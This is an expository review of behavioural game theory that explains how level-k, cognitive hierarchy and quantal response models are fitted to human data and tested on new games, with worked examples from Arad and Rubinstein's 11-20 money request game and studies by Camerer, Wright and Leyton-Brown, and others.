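# Predicting Behaviour in New Games by Combining Behavioural Theory with Human Data

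## The problem and the basic models of play

Behavioural game theory studies how people actually choose when each person's result also depends on what others do. A game specifies the players, the choices open to each, and what each receives for every combination of choices. Classical game theory works out what perfectly rational players would do if they also foresaw one another's choices correctly. People often choose differently, above all in initial play, when they first meet a game and have had no feedback. These departures are regular enough to model. Forecasting initial play in a game for which nobody has collected data is harder. Researchers try to do this by combining an explicit theory of behaviour with data from related games. They still disagree about how widely such forecasts hold and whether their successes come from the theory or the data.

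### The 11–20 game

Even a very simple game shows the difficulty. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) had 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University play a two-player game for real money. Each player requests and receives a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives another 20 shekels. The students had not studied game theory, and each played once against an unknown classmate.

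A strategy is a plan for playing the game, in this case either a single number or a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each number. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against what a player expects the other to do. The best response to a request of 20 is 19, which earns 39 shekels. The best response to 19 is 18, and so on down. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. No pair of single numbers is an equilibrium in this game, because at least one player could always do better by changing their number, so the equilibrium must be mixed.

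In equilibrium, players mix between two numbers only if both earn the same on average. A request of 20 earns 20 for certain. A request of 19 earns 19, plus 20 times the chance that the other player requests 20, so the two are equal when that chance is 5%. For 18 to earn the same, the chance of 19 must be 10%. The chance rises by five points with each further step down to 16, and 15 gets the remaining 25%.

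The students' requests differed from the equilibrium. About 7% of the students requested 15 or 16, compared with half in equilibrium, and 74% requested 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium.

Arad and Rubinstein also ran two variants with other students from the same university. In the cycle version, a player who requests 20 wins the bonus if the other requests 11. In the costless version, a request of 20 pays 20, but every lower request pays 17 plus the possible bonus, so undercutting further costs nothing. The table gives the rounded percentage of players who chose each number.

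| Request | Equilibrium, basic and cycle | Students, basic (108) | Students, cycle (72) | Equilibrium, costless | Students, costless (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 13 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 15 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| 16 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| 17 | 20 | 32 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 18 | 15 | 30 | 22 | 15 | 21 |
| 19 | 10 | 12 | 47 | 15 | 40 |
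| 20 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 15 | 15 |

The cycle version is awkward for a forecaster because play changed although the equilibrium stayed the same as in the basic game. The new rule matters only when somebody requests 11, which nobody does in equilibrium. Yet the most common request moved from 17 to 19, and the share choosing 19 roughly quadrupled. The samples are small (10% of 72 is seven people), but a shift of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The costless version produced nearly the same pattern as the cycle version, which counts against the idea that students stop undercutting because each further step costs them a shekel.

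### Steps of reasoning

Arad and Rubinstein designed the game to prompt the kind of reasoning described by the level-k model. In this model, a level-0 player follows some simple rule without considering the opponent. A level-1 player best responds to level-0, a level-2 player best responds to level-1, and so on. If the simple rule is to request the largest amount, 20, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 request 19, 18 and 17.

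Many studies assume instead that level-0 players choose at random, but level-1 players still request 19 in this game. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) shows that requesting 19 against an opponent who is equally likely to pick any of the ten numbers earns 19 plus a one-in-ten chance of 20 more, or 21 on average, which beats a certain 20. The same paper shows that a player's choice doesn't always identify their level. Level 9 requests 11, level 10 goes back to 20, and level 11 requests 19 again, so a request of 19 could come from a level-1 or a level-11 player.

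The students' explanations, which Arad and Rubinstein collected afterwards, settle most of that doubt. Nearly everyone who chose 18 or 19, and 77% of those who chose 17, described a chain of undercutting. Most requests below 17 were guesses. Only one student explained a 16 as four steps of undercutting, and nobody explained a lower number as five or more.

Arad and Rubinstein then fitted a mixture to the basic game. In their preferred version, 32% of choices are random, and the rest are 5% level-0, 13% level-1, 39% level-2 and 43% level-3. This mixture reproduces the frequencies of 17, 18, 19 and 20 almost exactly, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because it has four adjustable numbers for four frequencies. It predicts the same play in the cycle version, since the best responses from 20 down to 17 are unchanged, so it misses the move to 19. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that the new rule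 made 20 more prominent, so that students expected others to choose it and stopped one step below. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and a forecaster would have needed it beforehand.

The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changes what players believe about one another. A level-k player does not think everyone else is exactly one level lower, but best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts that has a single parameter, its mean tau (τ):

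f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

A level-k player believes that the share of level-h opponents, for each h below k, is

g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

Players correctly judge the relative numbers of less sophisticated opponents but overlook anyone who reasons through as many steps as they do or more. Level-0 players choose at random. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted data from many games, and they suggested using that value for other games.

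With a tau of 1.5, level 1 requests 19 in the basic 11–20 game. Level 2 believes that 40% of opponents are random and 60% are level 1, and requests 18. Level 3 believes that 28% are random, 41% are level 1 and 31% are level 2. It expects to earn 26.8 shekels on average by requesting 18 and only 23.8 by requesting 17, so it also requests 18, as does level 4. The model therefore predicts that about 45% of players request 18, 36% request 19, and no more than about 4% request 17, which was the students' most common request. When Arad and Rubinstein estimated tau from their own data, they obtained 2.36. The theory can be fitted to this game once the data are in, but a forecaster using the tau from older games would have predicted the students' requests poorly.

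### Noisy choice

Both models so far let players above level 0 pick the best option without fail (apart from the random choosers that Arad and Rubinstein added). Quantal response drops that assumption. Better options are chosen more often but not always, and a mistake becomes rarer as it becomes more expensive. The usual version is the logit formula. If option a has expected payoff u(a), the probability of choosing it is

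P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(b)), where the sum runs over all options b

The precision parameter, lambda (λ), sets how strongly people respond to differences in payoff. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows their choices approach perfect best response.

In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) draw the curve for precisions of 0.2 and 2, and the following example uses the same values. In the 11–20 game, against an opponent who chooses at random, requesting 19 is worth 21 shekels, requesting 20 is worth 20, and requesting 14 is worth 16. If the only options are 19 and 20, a player with a precision of 0.2 picks 19 with probability 0.55. If the only options are 19 and 14, the mistake costs five shekels instead of one, and the same player picks 19 with probability 0.73. With a precision of 2, the two probabilities are 0.88 and more than 0.999.

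Players may also anticipate the noise in each other's choices and take it into account. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines an equilibrium in which every player responds noisily to the others' noisy play and has correct beliefs about it. As the noise goes to zero, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. It keeps classical theory's assumption that beliefs are correct but drops the assumption that players always choose the best response. The cognitive hierarchy model instead keeps best responses and allows incorrect beliefs. Some models combine the two approaches, with players who reason a limited number of steps and respond noisily at each one.

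The logit formula depends on the size of the payoffs, so a precision parameter (lambda) fitted to one game can be used in a new game only if the units are consistent. Restating a game's payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies every difference by 100, which makes predicted play concentrate far more on the actions with the highest expected payoffs unless lambda is divided by 100. For this reason, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, converted the payoffs of ten older datasets to expected cents before pooling them. Units are easy to convert, but only data can show whether people respond to a one-dollar difference in the same way in a game about 5 dollars as in a game about 500.

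Money payoffs may also fail to capture what players care about. People turn down risky options with a higher average return, and many care what the other player gets. Theories of social preferences include this concern for the other player in the utility function, for instance by subtracting an amount from a player's own earnings when the two players' earnings differ. Such concerns matter little in the 11–20 game, since a player who undercuts takes nothing from the other, but they can fully explain how people play some other games.

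### New people and new games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division, so the first player doesn't need to predict the second player's response. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) uses this game in a thought experiment with invented data. Eight people each divide 20 dollars and give away 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 dollars. Two candidate rules for predicting these amounts are "pick a number between 6 and 9 at random" and "be self-interested but fair".

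A standard check in statistics is to fit a rule on part of the data and test it on the rest. The random-number rule passes this check however the eight people are divided, because those held out gave amounts in the same range as the others. Suppose the sum then falls to 5 dollars, and the invented offers are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The random-number rule no longer makes sense, since nobody can give away 6 dollars out of 5, but "self-interested but fair" still does. The original test could not distinguish the two rules because it only tried them on new people playing the same game.

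The example makes the theory look slightly better than it is. "Self-interested but fair" doesn't specify an amount, so something has to convert it into dollars. In a conventional model, that would be a parameter fitted to data. In Manning and Horton's method, it is a language model's background knowledge of how people behave. Even the obvious numerical version is not exact, since the invented givers part with an average of 37.5% of the 20 dollars but 30% of the 5. A theory can be right about the general pattern of behaviour in a new game and still need data to predict the amounts.

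Published studies differ in how they divide data between fitting and testing. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) examined 23,137 choices in 486 games with three actions per player. It divided the individual choices at random, so every game could appear in both sets. Under that division, a lookup table that predicts the most common choice recorded for each game does about as well as any model can, but it cannot make predictions for games missing from the table. Fudenberg and colleagues chose this division deliberately, and they note that extrapolation from one game to another would require dividing by game. Wright and Leyton-Brown divided by observation in an early version of their work, then switched to dividing by game because it protects better against overfitting, the error of fitting a model to accidents of the data at hand.

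Holding out whole games is a harder test than holding out people, but it can still be fairly easy, because the held-out games usually come from the same experiments as the rest and often the same subjects played both. From here on, a domain means one combination of a set of games or problems, a pool of subjects and a way of presenting the task. Out-of-domain prediction means prediction in a domain that supplied no data for fitting. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, also distinguishes between testing on new data from the same distribution and testing on data from a different one, and describes a formal measure for the second case called transfer error. The cycle version of the 11–20 game is a small example of out-of-domain prediction. It kept the same subjects, language and range of numbers and changed only one clause in the rules,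 but a mixture fitted to the basic game mispredicted how people played it.

### Keeping score

Most of the models above predict a distribution of choices, so a score has to compare one distribution with another. The KL divergence does this. If p(a) is the share of people who chose a, and q(a) the probability the model gave it, then

KL = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a)/q(a)]

It is zero for a perfect match and grows as the model gives less probability to what people did.

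In the basic 11–20 game, for example, with the numbers 11 to 16 grouped together, 20% of students chose a number in the group, and 32%, 30%, 12% and 6% chose 17, 18, 19 and 20. The Nash equilibrium puts 50% on the group and 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% on the other numbers, and its KL divergence is 0.21. Uniform random choice, with 60% on the group and 10% on each of the others, scores 0.47. The students' choices in the cycle version, used as a forecast for the basic game, score about 0.45. So human data from a version with the same equilibrium did hardly better than uniform random choice, and much worse than an equilibrium that students plainly do not play. Grouping makes divergences smaller, and over the ten separate numbers Manning and Horton report divergences of 1.00 between human play in the basic and cycle versions and 1.26 between the basic and costless versions.

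The grouping avoids an infinite KL divergence, which a model gets whenever it gives zero probability to something that happened, however good it is otherwise. In equilibrium nobody requests 11 to 14, but 13% of the students did. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that in 82% of their games every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that some subject took. They fixed this by adding a fitted chance of choosing at random. The cognitive hierarchy model avoids the problem because its level-0 players choose every option with some probability.

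Average log-likelihood is the mean of ln q over the choices people made, and higher is better. On any one dataset it ranks models exactly as the KL divergence does, and the difference between two models' scores converts into a ratio of probabilities, which is easier to grasp. In the grouped example, the equilibrium's average is −1.68 and random choice's is −1.94. The gap of 0.27 means that the equilibrium gave the students' choices about 1.3 times as much probability as random choice did, on a geometric average.

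Mean squared error is the average squared distance between prediction and outcome. It stays finite when a prediction is zero, and it gives large misses extra weight. Researchers use it for predicted frequencies and for predicted quantities, such as the price a person puts on a lottery ticket. Its size means little by itself, because people differ and no single prediction can match them all.

Completeness deals with that. It is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that a model captures:

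completeness = (error of naive guess − error of model) / (error of naive guess − lowest achievable error)

Fudenberg and colleagues applied this measure to the valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 students. The naive guess had a mean squared error of 103.81, and cumulative prospect theory, a well-known model of choice under risk, had 67.38. The best possible prediction from the lottery alone, the average valuation of each ticket, had 65.58. Cumulative prospect theory therefore achieved 36.43 of the possible 38.23 reduction in error, or 95%. Other researchers use the error of a flexible algorithm in place of the lowest achievable error. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, use a neural network as the ceiling and random play as the floor.

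How complete a model looks depends heavily on which games are selected to test it. Fudenberg and colleagues report that the cognitive hierarchy model is 68% complete on games in which no action is strictly worse than another, while the same model is 97% complete on games in which the level-1 action is much better than the alternatives against a random opponent.

Completeness has a more serious limitation for forecasting new games, because it normally scores a theory after its parameters have been fitted in the domain being tested. It therefore shows how well the theory could predict there if local data were available to tune it. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version for theories that make a spread of predictions without being fitted. This version scores the whole spread, so a theory scores lower if many of its permitted parameter values predict badly,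 even when one predicts very well. A flexible theory can also achieve high completeness just because it can fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes the usual companion measure, restrictiveness, which measures how well a model can fit synthetic data. A model that can fit nearly all of it rules out very little, so its success on human data is weak evidence for the theory it contains.

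### Ways of joining theory and data

The oldest method is to fit a theory's few parameters on one set of games and use the estimates to predict play in another. An algorithm can also learn, from a game's payoffs, which of several theories is likely to predict play best. It can search for games in which a theory fails, so that researchers can study the failures and revise the theory by hand. A neural network can set the theory's parameters separately for each game, for instance allowing more noise where the payoffs are complicated. Theory can supply an algorithm's inputs, such as which action a level-1 player would take, with their weights estimated from data. Theory can also restrict the algorithm's form, as in a network built so that relabelling a player's actions only relabels the prediction. Researchers can instruct a language model to decide in the way a given theory describes, then fit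 the mix of instructions to human choices in a few seed games, which are the games whose data are used to build the predictor.

A hybrid model uses both a behavioural theory and a data-driven part to produce its predictions. To find out which part accounts for its success, researchers need to test each without the other. They can run the theory with parameters taken from elsewhere, and train a black-box algorithm, a flexible learner that contains no behavioural theory, on the same data. For a language model, the equivalent comparison is a baseline agent that receives only the rules of the game.

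## Carrying a fitted theory from old games to new ones

The oldest way to combine theory and data is to fit a model's parameters on past games and keep them for the next one. This suits the cognitive hierarchy model because it has only one parameter, tau, the average number of steps of reasoning. If tau is roughly the same everywhere, a forecaster needs only the new game's payoffs.

### Where a tau of 1.5 came from

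Camerer and colleagues began with the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. In equilibrium everyone picks zero, but experimental groups usually average between 20 and 35. They fitted tau separately to each of 24 data sets from this game and its variants, choosing the value that brought the model's average closest to the observed one. The median was 1.30 and the mean 1.61, with a wide spread. Tau was 1.0 for a group of 20 chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds and 3.7 for game theorists. Tau was close to zero when the target was more than the average.

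They then estimated tau separately for 60 other games. These included matrix games from experiments by Stahl and Wilson, by Cooper and Van Huyck, and by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta. They also included 22 games with mixed equilibria and an entry game, in which 12 players decide whether to enter a market with limited room. The median estimate was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21. When they fitted one tau to each data set, the estimates ranged from 0.73 for the entry game to 1.73 for the Costa-Gomes games.

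The estimate of tau for the Stahl and Wilson games, 1.54, excludes three games in which many people chose an equilibrium action that no number of reasoning steps leads to. With those games included, the best single tau for the data set was zero, which would mean that everyone chooses at random. Camerer and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and describe 1.5 as an "omnibus guess".

To test the model's forecasts, they estimated tau on four of these five data sets and predicted the fifth, leaving out each data set in turn. This is out-of-domain prediction, since both the games and the subjects are new. The table gives the mean squared difference between predicted and actual choice frequencies.

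| Data set | Tau from the same data set | Tau from the other four | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and Wilson | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.088 |
| Cooper and Van Huyck | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.204 |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.137 |
| Games with mixed equilibria | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.039 |
| Entry game | 0.0005 | 0.0046 | 0.0049 |

With a borrowed tau, the model predicts better than Nash equilibrium in every row, though only just in the entry game. Camerer and colleagues conclude that the model loses only a little accuracy when tau is borrowed. That seems slightly generous, since the error more than doubles in two of the three collections of matrix games and grows about ninefold in the entry game.

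They also estimated the monetary value of each forecast, meaning how much more a player who best responded to it would have earned than the real subjects did. With a borrowed tau, the model captured between 17% and 71% of the gain available to someone who knew the true choice frequencies. Nash equilibrium captured at most 39%, and in the games with mixed equilibria a player who relied on it would have earned less than the subjects did.

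### The 11–20 game with a tau of 1.5

Camerer and colleagues published their guess eight years before Arad and Rubinstein published the 11–20 game, so the game is a fair test of it. In the basic version, the forecast puts far too few players on 17. The next table shows why, listing each level's expected payoffs, in shekels, given its beliefs about the lower levels.

| Level | Share of players | Payoff from 19 | Payoff from 18 | Payoff from 17 | Request |
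|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | – | – | – | random |
| 1 | 33.5% | 21.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 19 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 19.8 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 18 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 19.6 | 26.8 | 23.8 | 18 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 19.5 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 18 |
| 5 and above | 1.9% | about 19 | about 25 | about 26 | 17 |

Each number also receives a tenth of the random players, or 2.2% of the population. Level-4 players prefer 18 to 17 by only a tenth of a shekel. Because players above level 0 never make mistakes in this model, this small difference determines what nearly 5% of the population chooses.

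The same calculation works for the two variants. In the cycle version, a request of 20 wins the bonus if the opponent requests 11. Against a random opponent, a request of 20 therefore earns 22 shekels on average, and a request of 19 earns 21. Level 1 requests 20, and levels 2 to 4 request 19. In the costless version, any request below 20 earns an average of 19 shekels against a random opponent, so level 1 again requests 20. Levels 2 and 3 request 19, and higher levels request 18.

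| Request | Basic: forecast | Basic: students | Cycle: forecast | Cycle: students | Costless: forecast | Costless: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–16 | 13% | 20% | 13% | 8% | 13% | 15% |
| 17 | 4% | 32% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 18 | 45% | 30% | 4% | 22% | 9% | 21% |
| 19 | 36% | 12% | 45% | 47% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 2% | 6% | 36% | 13% | 36% | 15% |

The forecast using the old tau fails in the basic game but does fairly well in both variants. With 11 to 16 grouped together, its KL divergence in the basic game is 0.55, which is worse than random choice (0.47) and much worse than Nash equilibrium (0.21). In the cycle version, the forecast scores 0.38, against 0.72 for the equilibrium and 0.77 for random choice. In the costless version, it scores 0.20, against 0.26 for the equilibrium and 0.55 for random choice.

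The model also predicts that play moves towards 19 when the rules change. Arad and Rubinstein's mixture did not predict this in the cycle version, although they had fitted it to the basic game, because it has level-0 players request 20 in both versions. The cognitive hierarchy model has them choose at random, so the new bonus changes what level 1 does. Still, its forecast puts far too many players on 20 in both variants, and three small samples can't show whether its success with 19 is more than luck.

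### Ten experiments in one pool

Wright and Leyton-Brown tested which established theory predicts best, using data from ten experiments with 142 two-player games and about 14,000 choices. They fitted each theory to nine-tenths of the games, scored it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with many different splits of the games.

They compared six theories: Nash equilibrium with some added noise, quantal response equilibrium, the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-k model in which players sometimes err, noisy introspection, and quantal level-k. In noisy introspection, players think through beliefs about beliefs, with more noise at every step. Quantal level-k is a model by Stahl and Wilson in which players reason for at most two steps and respond noisily at each one.

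Quantal level-k did best on the pooled data and was best or nearly best on most of the separate data sets. Theories with only noisy response did better than those with only limited reasoning on some of the separate data sets, and worse on others. Wright and Leyton-Brown take this as evidence that noisy response and limited reasoning capture different things, and that a good forecast needs both.

On average, quantal level-k gave each held-out choice about 1.20 times as much probability as random guessing did, and the cognitive hierarchy model gave it about 1.16 times as much. In a game with three actions, a ratio of 1.20 is like giving the chosen action 40% instead of 33%. A held-out tenth contains roughly 1,400 choices, and the ratios multiply over all of them. Quantal level-k therefore made the full set of held-out choices about 10^109 times as probable as random guessing did, and the cognitive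 hierarchy model made it about 10^90 times as probable.

Wright and Leyton-Brown then systematically varied the number of levels in quantal level-k, what players believe about lower levels, and whether all levels are equally noisy. They recommend Poisson-QCH, a cognitive hierarchy model in which every player above level 0 responds noisily with the same precision. It has two parameters where quantal level-k has five, and it predicts slightly better, scoring about 10^110. The top-scoring variant reached about 10^113 with seven parameters, but its performance varied more from one division of the games to another. The differences between these models' scores are tiny per choice.

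Testing on held-out games mattered because a model's rank there matched its rank on the fitting data only 45% of the time, and one variant fell from 5th to 14th. But winning on held-out games doesn't prove that a theory describes how people think. In *Model Selection Accuracy in Behavioral Game Theory*, Healy and Park simulated players who follow a known model and ran a contest between several models. Many models made identical predictions, and cross-validation sometimes failed to pick the true one. This was often because the fitting procedure had estimated that a model had no noise, which made it fail badly on new data.

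The pooled data also contradict the old tau value of about 1.5. For the cognitive hierarchy model, Wright and Leyton-Brown put more than 99% probability on a tau between 0.70 and 0.76. Of the ten separate data sets, only the smallest, from Stahl and Wilson's 1994 experiment, supports a value near 1.5. For Poisson-QCH, they recommend a tau of 1.12. Much of the gap between the two models' values probably comes from how they handle mistakes. In the original model, random level-0 players are the only source of noise, so fitting noisy data requires many of them and therefore a low tau. Poisson-QCH has noise at every level and requires fewer. A forecaster therefore can't take a tau estimated for one model and use it in a different one.

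The lower tau of 0.73 hardly helps in the basic 11–20 game. Every player from level 2 upwards requests 18, and only random players request 17. The KL divergence is 0.50, which is still worse than random choice.

Wright and Leyton-Brown's test is also easier in one respect than the one Camerer and colleagues ran, because every experiment contributed games to both the fitting set and the test set in each division of the data. The models were therefore always tested on subject pools they had been fitted to, and often on the same people. Wright and Leyton-Brown offer their parameter values only as a starting point and advise users to refit them for each application, because behaviour varies between populations.

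### A better starting point for the reasoning

In all of these models, random level-0 play is mainly a convenience. It's hard to believe that anyone would choose an action that always pays badly as often as any other, or would expect other people to. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, replaced it with simple rules that use a game's payoffs but require no thought about what the other player wants. Four of these rules survived their selection:

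- choose the action with the highest possible payoff;
- choose the action with the best worst case;
- choose an action that can lead to the most equal payoffs;
- choose the action that pays most if the other player does the same.

Each rule f divides one unit of support among the actions it recommends, and the model adds up the support using fitted weights:

P₀(a) ∝ w₀ + Σ w_f · f(a)

The constant w₀ stands for random choice. A rule that recommends every action equally drops out for that game.

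On the same pool of ten experiments, this four-rule version clearly improved the predictions of level-k, the cognitive hierarchy model and a version of Poisson-QCH. Wright and Leyton-Brown had chosen the rules only for their effect on the Poisson-QCH model, yet the other two gained more, and the three models ended up much closer together in performance. Adding a fifth or sixth rule improved the fit but worsened the predictions. Wright and Leyton-Brown also ran an automated search over many more combinations, with 16 processes running for 1,200 hours each. The best model it found had the same four rules plus graded versions of all six rules, which measure how strongly each action satisfies a rule. They then dropped the graded versions of the other two rules, and this smaller model predicted about as well. In the four-rule version, the equality rule got by far the largest weight.

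These results make it less clear that steps of reasoning explain the accuracy of the predictions. In the four-rule model, an estimated 37% of players are at level 0. Adding graded versions of the four rules improves the predictions a little more and raises the estimate to 65%, so in that version most players don't reason about their opponents at all. The model still relies heavily on theory, since researchers thought of the rules, but that theory is different from the one about levels.

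The rules may also explain why play changed between versions of the 11–20 game. In the basic version, 19 has the highest possible payoff (39 shekels), while 20 has the best worst case and pays most if both players request it. The equality rule has no effect because any two equal requests pay equally. If level-0 players choose 19 at least five percentage points more often than 20, level-1 players choose 18 instead of 19, which would bring the forecast closer to the students' choices. In the cycle version, 20 can earn 40 shekels, so the other three rules all select it, and level-1 players respond with 19, the students' most common choice. The size of these effects depends on the fitted weights.

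### New games with mixed equilibria

Külpmann and Kuzmics (2022), in *Comparing theories of one-shot play out of treatment*, separated the fitting and test data more. They calibrated competing theories on existing data from different games and subjects, then compared the theories' likelihoods on new choices they collected. The new games had two players and two or three strategies, and in each game, equilibrium gives every strategy a positive probability. In an earlier paper, *On the Predictive Power of Theories of One-Shot Play*, they took parameter values directly from Wright and Leyton-Brown and applied them to hawk-dove games, in which each player does best by being aggressive when the other backs down.

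In the 2022 study, most theories had some predictive power in most treatments, but none was the best predictor in every treatment. Predictions improved significantly when they allowed for risk aversion, the preference for a safer option over a riskier one with a higher average payoff. With risk aversion included, Nash equilibrium was among the best predictors in four of the six treatment groups.

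The choice of games probably explains much of this apparent reversal of Wright and Leyton-Brown's ranking. In most of their games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to something people did, which can't happen in Külpmann and Kuzmics's games. Camerer and colleagues had already found that equilibrium predicts much better in games with mixed equilibria, where their own model improved on it only a little.

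This explanation fits the two groups in which Nash equilibrium did poorly. They contained players whose own payoffs were asymmetric, in variants of rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies (where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ). In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the *other* player indifferent, so raising a player's own payoff from one action shouldn't change how often that player chooses it. It is hard to believe that people playing a game for the first time behave this way.

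### Does level-0 behaviour carry over?

All of these forecasts assume that level-0 behaviour follows the same rule in the new game as in the old ones. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested this without specifying the rule. Their subjects saw a row of four or eight boxes and chose one. One box had a label unlike the others, such as "love" next to "hate", "detest" and "dislike". The payoff rules were the same for every box, so only the labels distinguished them.

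The experimenters used 36 such rows in three games. In the coordination game, two players win if they choose the same box, and in the discoordination game they win if they choose different ones. In hide and seek, the seeker wins if the boxes match and the hider wins if they don't. Eighty subjects played the coordination and discoordination games and 200 played hide and seek, with no feedback until the end.

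At every level above 0, a coordinator chooses whatever is most popular one level below, so the coordinators' favourite box is also the level-0 favourite. This was the odd box in every row but one, which the experimenters dropped. If level-0 players favour the same box in the other games, that determines the choice at every higher level. For example, a level-1 seeker looks in the odd box, so a level-2 hider avoids it. The table lists all the predictions and the share of choices that went to the odd box.

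| Role | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Odd box chosen (four boxes) | Odd box chosen (eight boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | odd | odd | odd | odd | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Discoordinator | other | odd | other | odd | 22.8% | 15.4% |
| Hider | other | other | odd | odd | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Seeker | odd | other | other | odd | 27.5% | 25.3% |

The theory predicts that exactly one of the three roles (discoordinator, hider and seeker) chooses the odd box at each of levels 1, 2 and 3, and that all three choose it at level 4. So whatever the mix of levels, the average rate of choosing the odd box across the three roles should be at least one-third. Allowing for errors lowers this minimum to 31.0% with four boxes and 27.6% with eight, but the observed averages were only 21.8% and 16.4%. The theory also implies that the number of boxes should hardly matter, but hiders and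 discoordinators chose the odd box noticeably more often with four boxes than with eight.

The test covers only level-k, not the cognitive hierarchy model, and it assumes that all roles have the same distribution of levels. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that the distribution may vary between games. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues had already considered differences between roles, but they thought a plausible shift in levels was unlikely to correct the prediction, because the odd box is the right choice at two of the four levels in each of the three roles. Their most damaging argument is that repairing the theory would require level-0 behaviour to differ between hiders and coordinators. Those roles differ only strategically, and level-0 players are supposed to ignore strategy.

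The payoffs don't distinguish between the boxes here, so the payoff-based rules from the previous section favour none of them, and the model forecasts that level-0 players choose at random. It then predicts that a quarter of coordinators choose the one box that differs from the other three, but more than three-quarters did.

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also criticise an earlier success for level-k. In 2007 Crawford and Iriberri fitted a level-k model to six older hide-and-seek games, some with boxes labelled A, B, A, A. Both hiders and seekers chose the middle A most often, seekers even more than hiders, and the fitted model reproduced this odd pattern. But Hargreaves Heap and colleagues count 18 possible patterns of this kind and show that plausible versions of the model could have reproduced seven of them. The best-fitting version also assumes that level-0 players favour the A's at the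 ends, although coordinators who saw the same letters mostly chose B.

Crawford replies to the criticism in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* and suggests a way forward for such models. Wolff (2017) supports the critics with further data from a discoordination game. Neither the original hide-and-seek model nor a modified one could account for how people played it, even when Wolff allowed for measured differences in which options they found prominent.

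### The levels of people and of populations

A forecast of how often people choose each action needs only the population's distribution of levels, so individuals can change level between games. Suppose that before each game every player drew a new level from one fixed distribution. Forecasts of overall frequencies would be as accurate as if players kept their levels, but a person's past choices wouldn't help predict their next one. If each person in a group did keep their own level, the group's distribution would also stay the same.

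Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, examined both kinds of stability in the same subjects. They played four "undercutting" games, presented as payoff tables, and six guessing games. In a guessing game, each player has a range of allowed numbers and a personal multiplier, and earns more the closer their guess is to that multiplier times the other player's guess. Subjects also took short tests of strategic and general reasoning.

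Georganas and colleagues found no correlation between a person's level in the undercutting games and their level in the guessing games. Rankings didn't carry over either, so knowing that Ann reasoned further than Bob in one family of games didn't help predict who would reason further in the other. Within the undercutting games, individual levels were moderately persistent and the distribution of levels was very stable. Within the guessing games, individual levels didn't persist and the distribution was unstable. The reasoning tests generally didn't predict people's levels.

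Earlier evidence that individuals are stable is weaker than it looks. In a 1995 experiment, Stahl and Wilson counted 35 of 48 subjects as stable, but a subject could qualify even if their later choices made it only 15% likely that they were still the same type. Camerer told Georganas and colleagues of a more convincing result from another experiment with 22 games, in which people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second. But those games were all similar, so this result is closer to the persistence within the undercutting games than to a test across families of games.

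The evidence for a stable population is better but still mixed. Tau was close enough to constant that Camerer and colleagues could predict play better than equilibrium did by using borrowed values, but it varied widely between subject pools. In one version of the beauty contest, it roughly doubled when the stakes rose from one dollar to four. A forecaster who knows the subject pool and the stakes could adjust for this. Adjusting is harder in the guessing games, where the distribution changed between similar games played by the same people.

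Georganas and colleagues suspect that people have several rules of thumb and that the setting determines which one they use. When the researchers changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the other player did, overall behaviour hardly changed and very few subjects made that choice. People who were best responding to beliefs about their opponents, as level-k players above level 0 do, would have switched to it. An earlier experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford found much better support for level-k in guessing games of the same kind, but its subjects had read much longer instructions and had to pass a test on calculating best responses before they began.

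## Letting an algorithm choose between theories: Fudenberg and Liang's matrix games

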